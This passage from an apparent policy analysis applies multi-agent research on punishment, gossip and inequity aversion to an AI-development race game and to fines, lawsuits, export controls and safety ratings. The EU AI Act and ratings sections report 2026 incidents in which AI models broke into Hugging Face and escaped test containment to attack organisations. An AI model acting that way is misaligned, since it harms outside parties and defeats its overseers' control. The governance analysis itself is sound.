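| Hughes and colleagues | −1 | −50 | 50 |
| McKee and colleagues | −4 | −40 | 10 |
| Köster and colleagues, target broke no rule | −20 | −35 | 1.75 |
| Köster and colleagues, target broke a rule | +15 | −35 | No cost |

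The four-site patch in Harvest illustrates the ratio's effect. An agent that eats the last apple gains 1 and prevents an expected 15 more from growing, a loss of 3 for each of the five agents that would have shared them. A fine can't undo that loss, but it may deter the next such act. If it deters one, a punisher that gave up 1 reward to impose it gains 2 overall, while one that gave up 4 loses 1. A punisher that gave up 20 would have to deter seven such acts to come out ahead.

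A fine of 50 is also a strong deterrent, since an agent should leave a single apple alone if the chance of a fine is above 2%. But nobody receives the 50 points, which are as much as the patch yields in a whole well-managed episode. Hughes and colleagues found that a single agent averse to earning less than the others could police Harvest by fining those that took too much. The orchard lasted, but the group lost a huge amount of reward to fines. The same kind of agent didn't help in Cleanup, because fines can discourage an agent from picking apples but don't make cleaning the river more rewarding.

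### Learning whom to punish

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) built agents that learn whom to punish by observing one another's punishments, using a method called the Classifier Norm Model.

1. Whenever one agent is in a position to hit another with a beam, a public record shows what it saw and whether it fired. Firing counts as disapproval and holding fire as approval. Every agent has access to the whole record, much as if gossip spread instantly.
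2. Each agent uses the record to train its own classifier, a neural network that looks at a scene and estimates the probability that the group would punish.
3. An agent that fires gets a bonus, α, if its classifier puts that probability at one half or more. If the probability is lower, it gets a penalty, β, which was twice as large as α in the main experiments. An agent that holds fire gets neither.

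The bonus solves the second-order free-rider problem by rewarding agents for punishing when the group would. Agents get no direct reward for obeying the norm, but learn to obey it because others punish them when they don't. A first hit freezes an agent for 25 steps and leaves a mark on it. A second hit before the mark fades deducts 10 points and removes the agent for 25 steps.

Vinitsky and colleagues tested the method in two games in which agents have to agree on a goal as well as work towards it. In the first, agents can replant berry patches in red, green or blue, and each colour grows faster the more of it there is. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from other colours, and the other half get twice as much from green, but all of them would rather eat than plant. The second game is a version of Cleanup with two types of pollution, in which apples grow only if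 the agents concentrate on removing one type. In both games, an agent's colour shows the work it last did, and agents that eat tend to turn grey, so others can recognise free-riding and tell who is doing it.

In both games, groups using the method earned more than groups of ordinary learners, even after subtracting the losses from punishment. They fired the beam about as often as ordinary learners in the berry game and more often in Cleanup, so the gain didn't come from less fighting. Because agents in these games fire to remove competitors for food as well as to punish, Vinitsky and colleagues conclude that the improvement came from a change in how agents used the beam.

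Vinitsky and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. When agents could learn only from sanctions they had observed themselves, they still did better than ordinary learners but not as well as with the public record, possibly because each classifier had far fewer examples. The norm was also fragile. In the main experiments, the classifiers stopped learning after 50 million steps. When they kept learning, the group's return rose sharply and then fell. This may be because once punishment has eliminated a behaviour, the record contains no new examples of it, and the classifiers lose the ability to recognise it.

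The method amplifies whatever pattern of punishment happens to arise early on, whether the resulting norm is good or bad. Some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent likes best. If every patch is red, a berry is worth 2 to half the agents and 1 to the rest, or 1.5 on average. A blue berry is worth 1 to everyone, so these groups gave up a third of the value they could have had. An agent that tries to change the colour by itself achieves little and risks punishment.

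Researchers have studied similar processes in people. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* examines how people learn their society's rules about enforcement by watching others punish. *Punish and Voice*, which used a public-goods game with both human and simulated players, found that punishment increases cooperation when players combine it with a signal about the norm, so that the target knows what the penalty is for.

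### Enforcing pointless rules

Even a pointless norm can be useful if it gives agents practice in enforcement. In Köster and colleagues' game, eight agents pick berries worth 4 points each. Berries are plentiful, but one colour is poisonous. Eating a poisonous berry has no effect for 100 steps, but after that every berry the agent eats is worth only 1 point. The delay makes it very hard for an agent to learn what caused the loss.

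In some groups, Köster and colleagues made the poisonous berry taboo. An agent that ate it appeared to the others in a different colour, and any agent that hit the marked agent with a beam gained 15 points instead of losing 20. Agents in these groups first became good at punishing marked agents and only then learned to avoid the berry. Groups without a taboo never learned to avoid it.

Groups that also had a taboo on a harmless berry spent less time poisoned than groups with only the useful taboo, apparently because the additional violations gave them more practice in punishing. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, a summary of the published study, Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) emphasise that this result appears only in a model where agents have to learn how to enforce rules. The second taboo raised the group's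 total reward only in the middle of training. Punishing an agent that has broken a taboo still leaves the group 20 points worse off overall, even though the punisher gains.

The experiment offers limited support for the idea that regulators should build up their skills on easy cases before they face a dangerous one. The experimenters decided what was taboo, marked every offender without error and paid agents to punish. A government can try to do the same for companies by passing laws, inspecting laboratories and funding a regulator, but no one is in a position to do it for powerful states.

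### Penalties in the worked race game

Suppose an inspector in the worked race game detects Fast conduct with probability d and imposes a fine f. With L at zero, the expected penalty, d × f, has to exceed 13 to make mutual care stable and 25 to make Careful dominant. If the inspector catches one Fast developer in four, the fine has to exceed 52 to make mutual care stable and 100, the value of the entire prize, to make Careful dominant.

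If the inspector also wrongly fines 5% of Careful developers, going Fast increases the chance of a fine by only 20 percentage points, so the fines have to rise further, to more than 65 and 125.

When the inspector can collect the fine also matters. A start-up that has spent everything on the race may be able to pay only if it wins, but a developer that wins a decisive advantage may be too powerful to fine. With a 25% chance of detection, the required fines are as follows.

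| Who can be made to pay | Fine that makes mutual care stable | Fine that makes Careful dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Any Fast developer | 52 | 100 |
| Only a Fast developer that wins safely | 83 | 286 |
| Any Fast developer except one that wins safely | 141 | 154 |

In the second row, the developer can pay only from the prize, so the fine can't be more than 100. Taking the whole prize would make mutual care stable, but it wouldn't make Careful dominant. In the third row, fines have to be higher than the prize in both cases, because they don't fall on the developer that gained most from going Fast.

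Smaller penalties can still help if the developers fear a disaster. A fine of 40 with a 25% chance of detection is an expected penalty of 10. At L = 100, that penalty means a developer needs to be only 33% confident that its rival will be careful, instead of 61%.

Exclusion is more powerful than a fine in this game because it punishes the Fast developer and also gives its chance of winning to the rival. Suppose a developer caught going Fast has to drop out before the race is decided, leaving the prize to its rival unless the rival has been caught too. With L at zero, going Fast against a Careful rival is worth 63 × (1 − d), which is less than 50 if d is above 21%. Against a Fast rival, going Fast is worth 35 × (1 − d²) and being Careful is worth 10 + 90d, so Careful is better if d is above about 25%. At that rate of detection, exclusion does about as much as a fine of 100, and it doesn't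 depend on the offender's ability to pay.

This also makes exclusion dangerous. A developer that gets a Careful rival excluded from the race can expect 100 instead of 50. That gain of 50 is almost four times what it could gain by going Fast against the same rival. As in the orchard, developers would have a strong motive to exclude competitors, however those competitors behaved. The power to exclude would have to belong to someone outside the race who could tell real breaches from false accusations.

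If only one developer were left in the worked game, the race would be safe, because that developer expects 100 from being Careful and only 70 from going Fast. But the excluded developer would get nothing, and the result would depend on the remaining developer having no new rivals to worry about.

### Fines under the EU's AI Act

The European Union has the most developed system of fines for AI companies. Under *Article 101* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition, the Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has to find that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Companies are fined for their conduct, regardless of their position in the race. Because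 a public body enforces the rules, no developer has to fall behind to punish another.

However, the maximum fine is small compared with what a race might be worth. A company with a turnover of $50 billion would face at most $1.5 billion. With a 25% chance of detection and payoffs in the same proportions as in the worked game, the fine would make mutual care stable only if the prize were worth less than about $2.9 billion. A violation could cost more than the maximum fine, since the company might also lose customers or be fined more than once. But a developer that expects to transform the world economy probably has a much larger prize in mind.

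*Article 93* also lets the European Commission ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This is the closest thing in the Act to exclusion, but it only keeps the model off the European market, and the company can go on developing its next one. If the company refuses the request, Article 101 allows a fine with the same 3% ceiling.

The first test of these powers concerns accidents in the summer of 2026 (Euronews, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies to its questions in early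 December, and that formal investigations might open that month or in January.

It is unclear whether the Act applies, because it exempts research. Stanciuc cites people familiar with the matter who think the accidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment, but Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers have disputed how far the Act reaches. If the exemption covers internal testing, a company in a development race could cut safety work at the stage when speed matters most and face a fine only for what it later puts on the market.

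The case also shows how much regulators depend on companies to report their own accidents, since outsiders can't see when a laboratory's staff skip a safety test. If disclosure leads to heavy fines, companies may disclose less, unless the penalty for concealment is heavier. Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for misleading the Commission as for breaking the underlying rules, so how well it deters concealment depends on whether the Commission would fine a company separately for each.

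Finally, the process is slow. About five months after OpenAI's disclosure, the Commission had not yet opened a formal investigation. Slow punishment would be almost useless for teaching simulated agents, which have to connect a penalty with the action that caused it. Companies can read the law and anticipate a fine, so it doesn't have to come immediately, though it does have to come while someone can still collect it.

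### Lawsuits and proposed laws in the United States

Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, following Florida in June (*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Tech Policy Press, 2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. Even if they win, OpenAI could respond by making its consumer products safer without doing more safety work on the systems it is racing to build.

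California's lawsuit, filed on 16 November, is more relevant to racing. It alleges that the Hugging Face break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). A win for California could establish that developers are liable for harm they cause while testing a model, conduct that the European exemption may leave out.

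The states pay for these lawsuits, so again no competitor has to pay for the punishment. But a lawsuit usually follows harm that someone can trace to the defendant. The threat of one can deter a developer from risking a moderate accident, but it does much less to deter a developer from risking a catastrophe whose damages would far exceed what it could pay. Courts may also take years to reach a verdict, and the race could be over by then.

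Members of Congress have proposed sanctions that could take effect before any harm occurs. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the publication Transformer, describes three proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

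In the worked game, evaluators inside a company would raise the probability of detection. If they caught half of all Fast developers instead of a quarter, the required fines would fall from 52 and 100 to 26 and 50. The power to block a model is closer to exclusion, particularly if it applies before the developer has gained an advantage from using the model internally. Approval before public release might come too late to prevent that advantage. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also not take effect for 18 months.

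A government that polices its own companies may lose the race between states if it slows them down while another country's developers carry on. A neutral referee would not face this risk. The government therefore has a motive to enforce its rules weakly, or to look for ways to slow the other country down as well.

### Chip export controls

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. These controls are more like the beam in Perolat and colleagues' orchard than like a fine, because they apply to Chinese developers no matter how careful they are. A loss that a developer takes whether it is Careful or Fast doesn't affect its choice between them. In the worked game, subtracting 20 from one developer's payoff in every outcome would leave its greed at 13 and its fear at 25.

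The controls could still make the race safer by allowing the leader to be more cautious. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when everyone's capability is public and enmity is at its maximum, the leader's safety level equals its lead. Increasing the lead from 0.4 to 0.8 would reduce the risk of disaster from 60% to 20%. However, the model assumes that the leader takes no more risk than it needs to win. In Roussel and colleagues' Subversion case, the laggard races because the leader has paused, so holding a rival back might also make that rival less careful.

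Evasion makes it harder to know how large the lead is. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believes smugglers are moving computers containing Nvidia chips (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). He also said that Nvidia had complied with the controls (Newsweek, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). The leader may slow down too much and lose the race if it overestimates the effect of the controls, or not slow down at all if it suspects widespread smuggling.

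Punishing also hurts the country that does it. Its chipmakers lose sales, and the target can retaliate by withholding something of its own. Hughes and colleagues suggest that simulated agents inclined to punish avoid hitting one another for the same reason. The controls also become much less effective once the rival can make enough good chips itself or has built the system it was racing to build.

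For export controls to work as a sanction on unsafe development, Chinese companies would have to be able to buy chips if, and only if, they did full safety work. The United States would need a way to check that work inside Chinese laboratories, and China would have to believe that the United States would keep supplying a competitor that followed the rules.

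## Reputation and what outsiders can see

A reputation is a record of past conduct that changes how others treat whoever earned it. It can deter defection even if nobody intends to punish. A regulator fines a careless developer to punish it, but customers may avoid that developer simply because they want a safer product. Reputation also differs from the desire to look good. A developer can lose business because of its record even if it doesn't care about its image, and the desire to look good may lead a developer to behave well even when a bad record wouldn't change how others treat it.

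Researchers call the underlying process indirect reciprocity. C cooperates with A after hearing that A treated B well, and avoids A after hearing that A exploited B. This avoids part of the problem with fines, because C may gain by choosing its partners well and so needs no extra reward. But C has to know what A did and judge it correctly, and A has to want something from C.

### Cleaning under one's own name

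McKee and colleagues gave agents in Cleanup a concern for how their contributions compared with everyone else's. Each agent has a contribution score, c, which rises when it cleans the river and fades by 3% a step, so that a piece of cleaning counts for half as much after about 23 steps. With c̄ as the group's average score, the agent learns from

reward = reward from the game − α × max(c̄ − c, 0) − β × max(c − c̄, 0).

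The first penalty applies to an agent that has done less than average, and the second to one that has done more. McKee and colleagues set α between 2.4 and 3.0 and β between 0.16 and 0.20, so the penalty for being below average is about 15 times the penalty for being above it by the same amount.

The researchers trained 120 agents in each of two conditions. In the identifiable condition, an agent received information about the contributions of everyone in its group of five. In the anonymous condition, it received information only about agents within nine squares. The researchers also recruited 120 people, who played both conditions in groups of five and earned half a penny a point. When players were identifiable, each had a figure of a different colour, and everyone could see a bar showing how much each player had cleaned. When they were anonymous, the other players all looked alike and each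 player saw only their own bar.

Among both agents and people, groups whose members were identifiable cleaned more and earned more. They also took turns at the river instead of dividing it into territories, and groups that relied more on turns tended to earn more. For the agents, turn-taking nearly follows from the reward formula, which gives an agent that falls behind a strong reason to clean and one that is ahead a slight reason to stop. The human players had no such formula, so their behaviour is better evidence that people respond to being identifiable. But they could also fine one another, and fines are easier to aim when players know who has been shirking, so concern for reputation may not explain the whole improvement.

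The human game also had greed but no fear. A player who free-rode on four contributors collected about 466 apples in an episode, compared with 372 for each player when everyone contributed. But a player who contributed alone collected about 150, more than the 110 each player got when nobody contributed. So the experiment shows that reputation can overcome a temptation worth about 47 pence, but not whether it can keep people cooperating when cooperating alone would leave them worse off than if nobody cooperated, as it would in the worked race game.

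### Gossip in the orchard

In McKee and colleagues' identifiable condition, information about contributions reaches everyone at once. *Gossip Agents* studies the case where this information has to spread from agent to agent.

1. Each agent forms opinions of the others it can see, on a scale from −1 to 1. An opinion moves up when the agent sees good conduct and down when it sees bad conduct, and otherwise stays where it was.
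2. Each agent then replaces its opinions with the average of those held by all agents within a certain distance, called the broadcast radius. A radius of zero means no gossip, and an infinite radius shares every opinion with the whole population.
3. An agent's reputation is the average of the population's recent opinions of it. At every step, the agent receives this number as a reward on top of what it earns in the game.

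The first test was a Prisoner's Dilemma with 15 agents, shuffled into new groups of five each round. Each agent rated others as good if they cooperated and bad if they defected against it when it had cooperated. If two agents defected against each other, neither rated the other. The agents consistently defected without reputation, but cooperated in about 95% of rounds with it.

The size of the reward for good standing largely explains this. The table shows an agent's reward per round once its reputation has settled, assuming all the others behave alike and an agent nobody has judged has a reputation of 0.

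| Agent's conduct | Payoff in the game | Reputation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates among cooperators | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Defects among cooperators | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Cooperates among defectors | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Defects among defectors | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Reputation turns a gain of 1 from exploiting cooperators into a loss of 1, and exactly cancels the gain from defecting against other defectors. The game is then no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma, so the experiment's contribution is to show that independent learners can learn to cooperate from scattered first-hand judgments. The broadcast radius made little difference, probably because the shuffling soon let each agent meet most of the others.

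The second test was Harvest with ten agents and the beam that removes its target. An agent's reputation falls if others see it eat one of the last two apples in view, stand in a bare patch of orchard, or fire at an agent with a good reputation. It rises if others see it leave one of the last apples alone. Firing at an agent with a bad reputation does not lower the shooter's reputation.

Average return per agent rose from about 50 without reputation to above 110 with it, even when the broadcast radius was zero, so most of the gain came from the reward for good standing rather than from gossip. Gossip made the harvest last longer, made results more consistent between runs, and helped agents aim the beam at those with bad reputations. But returns became less equal when opinions reached the whole population. The paper suggests that an agent known to everyone as an offender is exposed to repeated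 time-outs and struggles to recover its reputation. Gossip limited to nearby agents kept most of the benefit without this drawback.

Both studies build a desire for a good reputation into the agents' rewards. The second also assumes that agents share their opinions honestly, and its designers decided in advance which acts deserve a bad reputation. These assumptions are serious limitations outside the simulation. *Gossip Agents* itself cites work on evolving populations in which disagreement about who deserves a good reputation undermines cooperation.

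### What a bad name would have to cost

No designer can add a reward for good reputation to a company's profits, so a bad reputation will deter the company only if it leads to the loss of something the company wants. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models one way this might happen. Developers choose between safe and unsafe products, and users decide whether to adopt them. Users can pay a small amount for a media report on a developer, which is accurate with probability q.

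A developer earns b from each user who adopts its product, and making the product safe costs it c. If all users follow the reports, a safe developer expects qb − c and an unsafe one (1 − q)b. Safety therefore pays when

(2q − 1) × b > c.

With b = 0.4 and reports that are right 90% of the time, a developer would accept a safety cost of up to 0.32. In the simulations, cooperation broke down at a lower cost, about 0.25, because some users adopted every product without checking. The model tends to cycle. Once most products are safe, users stop paying for reports, and unsafe developers take advantage until reports are worth paying for again. From about 39% of starting points, the population instead ended up with only unsafe products and no users.

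In the worked race game, suppose Fast conduct gives a developer a bad reputation with probability 0.6 and Careful conduct does so with probability 0.2, because outsiders sometimes misjudge. If a bad reputation lowers a developer's payoff by 50, going Fast instead of Careful lowers its expected payoff by 0.4 × 50 = 20. With L at zero, this reduction is larger than greed (13), so mutual care is stable, but smaller than fear (25).

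| Chance of a bad name if Fast | Chance if Careful | Cost of a bad name | Deterrence | Mutual care stable | Careful dominant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 50 | 20 | Yes | No |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 50 | 10 | No | No |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 65 | 26 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 50 | 35 | Yes | Yes |

With a deterrence of 20, the game becomes a Stag Hunt in which a developer should be Careful if it is at least 42% confident that its rival will be. At L = 100, the confidence it needs falls from 61% to about 6%. Deterrence depends on the gap between the two probabilities, so errors weaken it, as they do with fines. Errors also hurt Careful developers, which in the first row each lose an expected 10 to undeserved bad names.

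These figures hold only if a bad name hurts the winner as much as the loser, but a developer that wins a decisive advantage may no longer need anyone's goodwill. If a bad name does no harm to a developer that wins safely, the expected loss from it against a Careful rival is 0.37 × 0.6 × 50 = 11.1 for a Fast developer and 0.5 × 0.2 × 50 = 5 for a Careful one. The deterrence is then only about 6, and greed returns. Reputation is therefore a better restraint in a long contest for customers than in a race that one developer can win outright.

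The developers also can't be relied on to gossip honestly about each other. If customers who leave one developer go to the other, a developer gains 20 by raising a Careful rival's chance of a bad reputation from 0.2 to 0.6, which is more than it would gain by going Fast itself. Whoever judges the developers also needs a reason to be accurate. In the model in *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025), where commentators are players too, factual reporting collapses and unsafe development increases when commentators lose little by being wrong.

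### The public record

Most of what outsiders know about a developer's safety work comes from the developer. The main documents are safety frameworks, which set out how a company will measure and limit severe risks, and system cards, which describe a particular model's abilities and the tests it went through.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recounts that they also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits set in advance. Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework. Twelve of the twenty have, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and tracks company policies. Six of the others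 have published nothing of the kind, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, while IBM and Samsung have published documents that fall short of a framework for severe risks. Two of the six, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), still had no framework two years after the summit.

Checking whether a company does what its framework says is much harder. Outsiders have had the same difficulty with earlier promises, which companies made to the White House from 2023. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke these promises into 30 yes-or-no items and looked for evidence in what 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On protecting model weights, the files someone would need to steal to copy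 a model, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

A company that scores zero here may have protected its weights but kept quiet so as not to help thieves. Outsiders can't tell from the public record whether a silent company is careful or careless. In the worked game, this pushes the two probabilities of a bad name closer together. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody set up a way to monitor the White House promises or tell the public how companies were carrying them out.

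Companies have since become less open in some respects. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave them an average score of about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the fall may reflect new questions and a different set of companies, but some companies also stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before. Meta's score halved, and OpenAI's fell by 14 points. Companies revealed least about their training data, the computing power they used for training, and how people use their models. Information about computing power is particularly relevant to a race because it would help rivals judge how fast a developer is moving.

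Outsiders also see the record late, because system cards usually accompany a public release and a developer can gain an advantage by using a model internally first. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI was the only company to disclose how outside testing related to internal use, and it said that outsiders finished testing only after a period of broad internal use. Almost no company gets a fully independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay outside testers, and other companies reveal little about whether their testers are free to publish what they find.

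Employees see much more than outside testers do, and they could be the best source of honest gossip. But a company can restrict what its employees say, while an agent in the orchard can't stop its neighbours from sharing what they see. Only two of the nine companies in the index, Anthropic and OpenAI, have published their whistleblowing policies. Meta's policy is reasonable on paper, but the company has enforced an agreement that stops a former employee from criticising it.

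### Whether ratings track safety

Several organisations rate AI companies from the public record. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, asks a panel of seven experts to grade companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that companies may answer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores only the text of the twelve published frameworks, against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Five companies appear in both sets of ratings.

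| Company | Framework score, 2025 | Overall grade, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C |
| Meta | 21% | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 16% | F |

The ratings place the same companies at the top and bottom of this list, but this is only mildly reassuring because they rely on much of the same evidence. They rank Meta and Google DeepMind differently because Meta's framework makes more explicit commitments, while Google DeepMind does better on wider measures such as safety research. A developer deciding where to spend effort would therefore set different priorities depending on which rating it followed.

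Neither rating shows directly whether a company is safe. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are true. Stelling and colleagues note that a framework can score well even if the company ignores it. For example, xAI released its Grok 4 model without a system card, although its framework promised to share test results. Without independent audits, they say, outsiders can't tell whether a company's practices are better or worse than its documents suggest. They also disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third with 24%.

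Ratings can also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's 34% was for version 2.2 of its framework, from May 2025. METR's *Published company policies* lists five newer versions, starting with version 3.0 in February 2026. Version 3.0 weakened the company's commitment to pause development, one of the promises that matter most in a race.

The accidents of summer 2026 offer a rough check on these ratings. The index published in July ranked Anthropic and OpenAI first and second, yet their models were the ones that had attacked other organisations. A company can therefore rank at the top and still have serious containment failures. The accidents don't show that the ranking was backwards, because both companies test very capable agents and both reported what happened, while a lower-rated company might have had a similar accident and said nothing. Like a heavy fine, a rating that counts reported accidents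 against a company may discourage it from reporting them.

Another weakness is that companies mostly compare themselves with one another. In McKee and colleagues' formula, an agent loses nothing if it cleans as little as everyone else, so the penalty can stop individuals from falling behind but can't stop the whole group from cleaning less. Something similar may be happening among the leading developers. Wan and colleagues found that the five they scored from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all ranked in the middle for transparency. They suggest that large companies want to avoid a low rank but have little incentive to seek a high one.

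The most important promises have weakened in this way. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approach dangerous limits, according to the Future of Life Institute, and some of them made the pledge depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement. Anthropic and OpenAI have also endorsed the option of a pause, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support one, but only if the other leading companies stop at the same time on terms everyone can verify, and none of them has promised to go first.

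Developers in the worked game would behave this way if the harm from a bad reputation were enough to overcome greed but not fear. They would also talk this way if reputation had no effect on them and they only wanted to sound responsible.

### Who would withhold cooperation

Some evidence suggests that companies care about their ratings. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced that five leading companies had answered the Future of Life Institute's survey for the first time. Five of nine answered in 2026, though xAI, which had taken part before, did not. Press coverage has also changed specific practices. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues recall that after the news site Vox exposed contract clauses forbidding former OpenAI employees to criticise the company, OpenAI removed them. But answering a survey and deleting a clause require little sacrifice.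 A company that cut safety work less in a close race could lose its lead, and it would take that risk for its reputation only if someone important would otherwise leave.

Customers have a reason to leave when they are the ones at risk. Companies that sell mainly to businesses tend to be more open, including the three highest scorers in Wan and colleagues' index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs. Their clients may insist on knowing what they are buying. But none of the three is a leader in the race, and they may lose less by being open. Customers also have much less reason to care about a catastrophe that would mostly hurt other people. If a Fast developer has the better model, a customer who switches to a Careful rival gets a worse one, while everyone shares the reduction in risk. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues' model leaves out this problem because it includes only harm to the user.

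Skilled staff may have more influence than customers, since a developer can't easily replace them and they know more about its conduct. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies respond to public ratings particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. They also suggest that investors could use ratings to judge their exposure to risk. But an investor who expects the winner to take most of the market might prefer the faster developer, and so reward the conduct that lowered its rating.

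Governments can withhold more from developers than anyone else can, and the developers that lose out are not always the careless ones. Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after its concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance led it to refuse unrestricted use of its model. Limits on military use are not the same as safety work, but the case shows that the same decision can give a developer a good name with one audience and a bad one with another. If developers were more likely to lose an important customer by being Careful than by being Fast, reputation would push them towards Fast.

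Governments can also penalize companies for breaking their published commitments. California's SB-53, for example, allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own safety framework. Such fines discourage companies from breaking promises but also give them a reason to promise less. Stelling and colleagues found that frameworks often say a company "may consider" an important step such as pausing, which is hard to violate. Ratings that score vague wording low, as theirs does, counter this incentive, but only to the extent that companies care about their scores.

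Reputation can do less to encourage cooperation in a race between two states. Indirect reciprocity depends on third parties, and two powerful rivals already watch each other closely without relying on others' reports. Allies, trading partners and suppliers of chip-making equipment could in principle favour whichever state develops AI more carefully. But they would need to know what happens inside laboratories that the state may be keeping secret, and many of them depend too heavily on one side to abandon it.

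Ratings of companies in different countries are also hard to compare. Chinese developers answer more to domestic regulators than to a foreign public. The Future of Life Institute explains Chinese rules to its panelists so that they don't mistake a different system for a lack of safety work. Even so, DeepSeek received an F, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D−. If Chinese developers expect a poor grade from Western raters whatever they do, the grade gives them no reason to be more careful.

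## Inequity aversion and the sharing of gains

Inequity aversion is a dislike of unequal earnings. It changes how much an agent values its own gains, so it can restrain the agent even if nobody else responds, whereas a bad reputation restrains an agent only if others treat it differently. The idea comes from behavioural economics. In the Dictator game, one volunteer decides how much of a sum of money to give to an anonymous stranger. A selfish player would give nothing, but most people give between 10% and 50%.

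### Envy and guilt

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed the standard formula in 1999. If N players earn r₁ to r_N, player i's utility is

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0),

where both sums run over the other players. The α term lowers a player's utility when others earn more, and the β term lowers it when others earn less. Hughes and colleagues compare these to envy and guilt, though the simulated agents feel neither. If an agent earns 6 while two of its four peers earn 10 and the other two earn 2, its utility is 6 − 2α − 2β. Fehr and Schmidt expected most people to have a larger α than β, but the evidence on this is mixed.

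In Harvest and Cleanup, agents eat apples at different moments, so a comparison of rewards at a single step would mean little. Hughes and colleagues instead compare running totals that fade over time. An agent's smoothed reward at step t is

eₜ = γλ × eₜ₋₁ + rₜ,

where γ is the discount factor and λ controls the rate of fading. Every agent can see everyone's smoothed rewards, and these replace r in the two penalty terms. If γλ is 0.95, for example, an apple still counts for 0.60 after ten steps and 0.08 after fifty.

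Smoothing makes the penalties recur. An agent that is one apple ahead of all the others loses β at once, 0.95β at the next step, and so on, for a total of about 20β. Hughes and colleagues got their best results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. At this rate of fading, even a β that small would cancel the whole reward from an apple.

The timing of the penalties also matters. Overharvesting brings an immediate reward but does its damage later, so learning agents struggle to link the damage to the overharvesting. While an agent is pulling ahead, inequity aversion penalises it or prompts others to fine it. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, guilt no longer helped in Cleanup and envy no longer helped in Harvest. Companies can foresee delayed harm, so they need an early signal less than these agents do.

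### Guilty cleaners and envious police

Guilt worked best in Cleanup. In groups of five guilty agents, two consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group earned far more than selfish agents without relying on fines. Cleaning is the quickest way for an agent that is ahead to reduce its guilt, because it makes apples grow for the others. Guilt helped only a little in Harvest, where the lead changes quickly with the arrangement of the apples and being ahead is a poor indicator of overharvesting.

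Cooperation in Cleanup also required most agents to be guilty, because selfish agents could easily exploit guilty ones. Hughes and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which defectors earn d in the short term and cooperators earn a smaller amount, c. Guilt lowers a defector's payoff by β × (d − c) × the share of agents that cooperate. If nobody cooperates, the penalty is zero, so guilt gives no agent a reason to be the first to cooperate.

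Envy can work even when only one agent is envious. In Harvest, one such agent's fines protected the environment but greatly harmed the group. With α = 5 and five agents, each point of a rival's lead lowers an envious agent's utility by 1.25 points. The envious agent therefore gains by giving up 1 point to take 50 away from an agent that is well ahead.

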